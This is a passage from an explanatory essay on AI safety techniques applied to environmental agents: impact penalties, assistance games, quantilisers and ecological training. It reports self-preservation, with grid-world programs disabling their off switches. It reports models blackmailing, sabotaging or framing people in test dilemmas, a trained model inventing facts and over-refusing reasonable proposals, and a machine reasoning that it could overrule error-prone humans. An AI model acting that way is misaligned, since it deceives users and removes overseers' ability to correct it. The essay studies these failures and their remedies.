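The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. Breaking a vase changes how well the program could do on any goal that involves vases. If the program stays able to pursue many goals, it probably also stays able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

Turner and colleagues tested this penalty in five tiny grid worlds. A program without the penalty pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. With the penalty and 30 random goals, the program got the best possible result in all five worlds, and even five random goals could be enough to prevent side effects. But this program planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world, which nobody has for an ocean. A version that learned without such a model still disabled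 the switch.

In a hypothetical repair task, a program has to restore the fish in an overfished bay, and its main reward is the share of the lost stock that returns. Its three other goals are to catch fish, to have plenty of seals and to have plenty of seabirds. It can replant the seagrass where young fish shelter, or cull the seals that eat them.

| Plan | Main reward | Fish goal | Seal goal | Seabird goal | Penalty ÷ 100 |
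|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Replant seagrass | 1.0 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Cull seals | 0.8 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.6 |

The adjusted reward is 1 − λ for the seagrass and 0.8 − 0.6λ for the cull. If λ is below 0.5, the program replants the seagrass. Between 0.5 and 1.33 it kills the seals, and above 1.33 it does nothing. At Turner and colleagues' default of 0.67, it would kill the seals. The seagrass plan gets a higher penalty because it helps more living things. Half of that penalty is for the extra fish, which are the purpose of the project.

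Penalizing only losses would fix this example, because the seagrass would then carry no penalty and the program would choose it at any λ. Turner and colleagues also penalize gains because a program that avoids being shut down becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage this. In their tests, the version that penalized only losses disabled its off switch.

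*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a similar case. If a robot found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing another job, the penalty would discourage it from doing so. Designers could tell the program which changes are good, but then they would have to specify what people value, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

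The comparison with doing nothing causes more trouble. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is safe for a cleaning robot but not for a program driving a car on a motorway. Managing a warming planet is more like driving, and each of the usual baselines goes wrong in its own way:

- Today's world. Warming then counts as a change even if other people cause it, so the program has a reason to interfere with them. In one grid world, a program with this baseline stopped a moving pallet that was none of its business.
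- A world in which the program never acted. A program with this baseline earned its reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt. A program that shaded a coral reef through a heatwave would likewise have a reason to let the reef die afterwards.
- Doing nothing from now on. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but it would be dangerous for a program that cools the planet with aerosols. Stopping would bring the hidden warming back, so every further release would count as a large change.

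An expert could write a safer baseline, such as carrying out the climate policies governments have already announced, but writing it would take work and people would argue about it.

Even the weight, λ, is hard to choose. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the program does something useful. In the bay, a designer who did this would stop at the seal cull, because it is the first plan to score above zero. Lindner and colleagues warn more generally that lowering λ in steps can take the program straight from inaction to harm.

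They also suggest using the measure as a signal that the program should ask a person. The program would then ask about both the seagrass and the cull, and someone who knew the bay could choose the seagrass. This seems the best use of the idea for repair, since a plan that would cause a large change is worth checking, even if the size of the change is a poor reason to reject it.

### Leaving the machine unsure what people want

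Russell proposes giving the machine an objective that leads it to ask people before acting. Its goal is to satisfy people's preferences, but it doesn't start out knowing what they are and has to learn them from what people do. Researchers call this an assistance game. A machine told to reverse ocean acidification would know that people want healthier seas, but not how they feel about losing a quarter of the oxygen in the air, so it would ask before using it.

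Quanta Magazine explains the reasoning with a robot that might book an expensive hotel room for someone called Harriet. The robot thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, its options compare as follows:

- Booking without asking is worth 10.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 18, because Harriet accepts 60% of the time, when the room is worth 30 to her on average, and otherwise refuses.

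The same calculation gives the robot a reason not to disable its off switch. If Harriet reaches for the switch, she probably knows something about her preferences that the robot doesn't, so stopping serves the robot's objective too.

The robot's reason to ask disappears once it is sure. If it knows the booking is worth between +5 and +15, it knows Harriet would accept, so asking gains nothing. A machine that has watched people for years may be sure about most things and may sometimes be wrong.

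The reason also weakens if people make mistakes. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking is then worth

18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 18 − 26e,

because a wrong answer either loses a good booking or allows a bad one. Above an error rate of about 31%, the robot does better by booking without asking. A machine managing the climate might well conclude that people judge slow and distant damage badly. It would then have a reason to overrule them, and this could lead to something like Coeckelbergh's Green Leviathan.

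A machine can also be confidently wrong because its designers gave it too short a list of things people might care about. If the list omits oxygen, the machine won't consult people about it. Turner and colleagues cite work by Ryan Carey showing that the approach depends on describing people's possible preferences correctly. Uncertainty therefore reduces the problem of omissions but doesn't remove it.

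The idea is still some way from ordinary practice. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours (*The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*), Russell said that nearly all the technical methods in his textbook still assumed a known objective. Language-model agents can ask questions, but they don't necessarily learn when to ask them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained agents to avoid mistakes with their software tools, but none of the trained versions learned to ask when it was unclear which contact a task referred to.

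### Whose preferences?

The hotel example involves only one person, Harriet, but many people use a river. If a water company's machine asks the company whether to drain a wetland, the company may well say yes. The machine has then done everything the game requires, even though it never asked the people downstream.

80,000 Hours says that if everyone has a machine that serves only them, selfish people gain an advantage. It adds that a machine that serves everyone equally might leave its owner to help poorer people elsewhere, so few customers would buy it. Russell doesn't think there is an obvious solution.

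The machine can't question future people or observe their behaviour, so they count only as far as living people care about them. The machine may underestimate how much living people care if it learns from their behaviour. Suppose it infers from people's saving and borrowing that they discount the future by 5% a year. Damage of $1 trillion in a hundred years would then count as less than $8 billion today. Most people, if asked directly, would say their great-grandchildren matter more than that.

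Other species can't answer either, and human preferences protect only the species people know and care about. A court or government could appoint people to speak for future generations and particular ecosystems. These representatives would need real power to refuse, and they would disagree with each other.

A machine can also change people's preferences. Russell points to video recommendations that make viewers more extreme, and so easier to predict. Similarly, getting people used to a dead bay could be easier for an environmental machine than restoring it. Russell proposes that machines also learn which influences on their preferences people would accept. That would rule out obvious manipulation, but children who have never seen a living bay may not know what they have lost.

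### Aiming for enough

Some researchers would change how the AI searches for plans, because the highest-scoring plans are the most likely to be strange or to exploit an error. Zhang and colleagues found this with the faulty climate simulator.

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a quantiliser, which starts from a trusted source of ordinary plans, such as those human planners would suggest. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. Its guarantee is easy to state:

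expected harm ≤ expected harm of an ordinary plan ÷ q

If one ordinary plan in 100,000 would be a catastrophe, then with q at 1%, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most one in 1,000. A maximiser would always choose such a plan if it scored best.

The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary plans, and in environmental work these can be bad. Many projects, for example, plant trees on African savanna. If those projects scored best on tree cover, a quantiliser that picked from the top 10% could choose one of them every time. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. A hundred separate choices, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, have a combined chance of nearly 10%. A quantiliser seems much better suited to preventing bizarre disasters than to correcting mistakes that people already make.

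Jobst Heitzig, who also worked on the AYS experiments with Strnad, has developed agents that aim for an acceptable range. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), he and his colleagues give an agent several measures and a set of acceptable combinations of their expected totals. At each step, the agent works out what it still needs from each possible next situation and keeps this achievable. Many courses of action usually meet the requirement, so designers can have the agent choose among them by other criteria, such as avoiding unusual actions.

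Like O'Neill and colleagues' thresholds, this prevents the agent from sacrificing one measure to improve another. It can also have an upper limit, so the agent gains nothing by removing more carbon than people asked for.

A plan that meets a target on average can still be dangerous. If the acceptable range is 340 to 360 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a plan with an even chance of ending at 280 or 420 would pass because its average is 350, even though both outcomes are outside the range. Designers would therefore need to limit the spread of outcomes as well. The mathematical guarantee also applies only to small decision problems that the agent fully understands, so it doesn't cover the climate.

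### Training on how nature and people depend on each other

Language models offer another possibility, which is to change the dispositions they bring to a vague request. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, started with what models think of biology. They gave ten models 50 engineering problems, each with six possible sources of ideas. Three were biological, such as the structure of a mantis shrimp's club, and three were not, such as computer simulations of materials. The models estimated each source's chance of leading to a breakthrough, and the score was

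average for biological sources − average for other sources.

Scores ranged from −0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to +0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers trained the two lowest-scoring open models, both small, on parts of a collection of 6,636 papers about biological solutions. Llama 3B's score rose from −0.141 to −0.009 and Qwen 3B's from −0.111 to −0.057, with little change in general ability.

This shows that a few million words can change a model's stated opinions, but not that the model would protect anything. A model could admire spider silk and have no interest in keeping spiders alive. The researchers later dropped the measure. *Teach reality, not ethics* explains that they had never shown that it predicts behaviour, and that it pointed the wrong way for one model.

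That October 2026 study used a different collection and tested decisions. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote each of the 934 main documents by turning a real scientific paper into an account of a decision, and a separate model checked for relevance. The documents describe how people affect ecosystems, how ecosystems support people and supply ideas useful to AI, and the consequences of irreversible loss. The hope is that a model that understands these facts will conclude through its own reasoning that it should protect nature, and will act on that conclusion.

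The researchers tried this on five open models. In one test, the model decided how much of a quota to take from a harmful source, and in the other it picked from fixed options. The table gives the number of harmful decisions before and after training:

| Model | Dividing a quota (out of 300) | Fixed options at the highest pressure (out of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 → 0 | 22 → 14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 105 → 3 | 21 → 5 |
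| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 → 0 | 14 → 10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 109 → 85 | 17 → 1 |
| Phi-4 | 52 → 6 | 22 → 22 |

Three of the trained Qwen3.8-27B's answers were unreadable. The two tests often disagree. Phi-4 looks much safer on one test but no different on the other, so a company that ran only one could badly misjudge the model.

The content of the training documents seems to matter. A smaller model found the option that was good for everyone in 22 of 40 scenarios before training, in 33 after training on the ecological documents, and in 17 after training on similar documents with no living things in them.

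The most realistic test put Qwen3.6-27B in the role of a risk analyst at an insurer. It reviewed 27 proposals that would do serious ecological damage, although this was not stated in any of them. One described a peat bog only as black, spongy ground that shook underfoot. When told that it would be replaced unless it approved enough financing, the original version of the model declined 16% of the proposals and the trained version declined 72%. When also told to sound environmentally friendly but base its decisions on the numbers, the original version declined 4% and the trained version 53%.

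Without pressure, the trained version declined 74% of the bad proposals, compared with 99% for the original, and mostly approved the rest with conditions. It invented facts, such as species names or legal protections, in about a quarter of the answers the researchers checked, compared with about a sixth for the original. It was also over-cautious about reasonable proposals three times as often as the original. An environmental adviser that makes up protected species would soon lose people's trust, even if its decisions were better.

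### A rule against misanthropy

Training a model to value nature could teach it to value people less. *Teach reality, not ethics* addresses this with a rule that no document may present human absence or hardship as a good outcome. The researchers manually removed source material that implied landscapes do better without people.

They tested the result with a scenario in which children will go hungry tonight unless the model takes everything it can from a source whose use harms the environment. Every model fed the children at every level of pressure, both before and after training. The training therefore did no harm here, but the test can't show whether the rule made a difference. To find out, the researchers would have to train another copy without the rule. Few models would let children starve, so they would also need harder cases, such as a proposed nature reserve that would displace a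 village, which many models might approve.

The rule also fits awkwardly with the study's title. Wildlife does recover in some places after people leave, and omitting this from a collection teaches an ethical choice along with the facts. That choice seems right, but the model's earlier training will have included such recoveries, so it probably still has to learn that they aren't a reason to remove people.

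### Which training carries over?

No collection can include every wetland, so the training has to carry over to situations outside the collection. The best evidence that it can comes from work unrelated to ecology. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases.

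Training the model on about 10,000 examples of refusing in dilemmas very similar to those in the test lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got a similar improvement with much less text by using conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Those conversations look very different from the test, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test could improve the test score without improving the audit results, which is dangerous because it makes the problem harder to see.

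Training an AI on documents about its intended values can also help. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. In one experiment, training on documents about this constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This suggests that thousands of examples of not draining wetlands may teach an environmental agent little about forests. Explaining why irreversible harm matters should work better, and *Teach reality, not ethics* does something similar. Nobody has yet run Kutasov and colleagues' comparison on ecological decisions.

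There is also reason for caution about the whole approach. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came from the same company as Kutasov and colleagues' results, seven months later. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more encouraging. In that study, AI agents developed training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

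These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could already measure well, whereas there is no equally good measure of whether a model will respect an ecosystem. Until there is one, developers should treat a trained disposition as one layer of protection and assume that it will sometimes fail.

### Limits on what the machine may do alone

Limiting an AI agent's authority helps even if its objective and training are flawed. An agent that can only propose plans can't drain a wetland by itself.

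People can't approve every action, so the usual compromise is to require approval only for irreversible ones. Suppose an agent managing a river takes 200 actions a day and 1% of them are irreversible. A person would then have two decisions to make each day, which is manageable. But if the sorting software misses one irreversible action in twenty, an unapproved one will get through about every ten days. Small reversible actions can also add up to irreversible harm. Taking slightly too much water on one day can be undone, but doing it every day through a dry summer can wipe out the river's frogs. The agent therefore needs limits on running totals as well as on single actions.

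Approval rules also favour delay, which can cause irreversible harm too. A species can die out while its rescue plan awaits approval. A sensible rule would give the approver a deadline and state beforehand what happens if they miss it.

Agents can also do damage by accident. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a study by Li in which leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of cases where they didn't yet know whether the first attempt had worked. Repeating an email is harmless, but releasing water from a dam twice could flood a town. Giving each command a unique label, so that the equipment ignores duplicates, cut the rate from 28% to 4% in one comparison. Ordinary engineering fixes like this may prevent more harm than improving an agent's values would.

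Staged deployment means trying the system on one pond, then one river, and only then a whole region. It catches failures that show up quickly and often, but it can miss rare ones. Even if trials on 30 ponds all go well, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%, and the ponds may have little in common with a river. Slow failures are even harder to catch, because soil loss under a plantation or the collapse of a fish stock may take longer to appear than any company is willing to wait.

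An off switch has to work and be safe to use. A restoration planner can be switched off without harm, but switching off a program that controls floodgates or aerosol releases could cause the disaster it was preventing. Operators of such programs need a tested way to take over by hand. People also become reluctant to use an off switch when a lot depends on the machine. It is best to plan the handover before anyone relies on the system, and to practise it regularly.

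Somebody outside the organisation should also be able to call for a stop. If only the water company can switch off its agent, the switch protects the company but not the village.

The remedies work best in combination, since each covers different failures:

| Failure | Remedy that helps most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan cuts food or housing | A floor for each household | People who are removed or never born |
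| The plan damages something nobody listed | An impact measure that prompts a question | The measure treats repair as damage |
| The machine resists correction | Uncertainty about what people want | The machine becomes sure, or expects people to be wrong |
| The top-scoring plan is bizarre or relies on an error | A quantiliser or an acceptable range | Ordinary plans that are already harmful |
| A model follows the metric under pressure | Training that explains the reasons | Situations unlike the training |
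| An agent does something irreversible | Approval, staged trials and an off switch | Slow damage, and approval from the wrong people |
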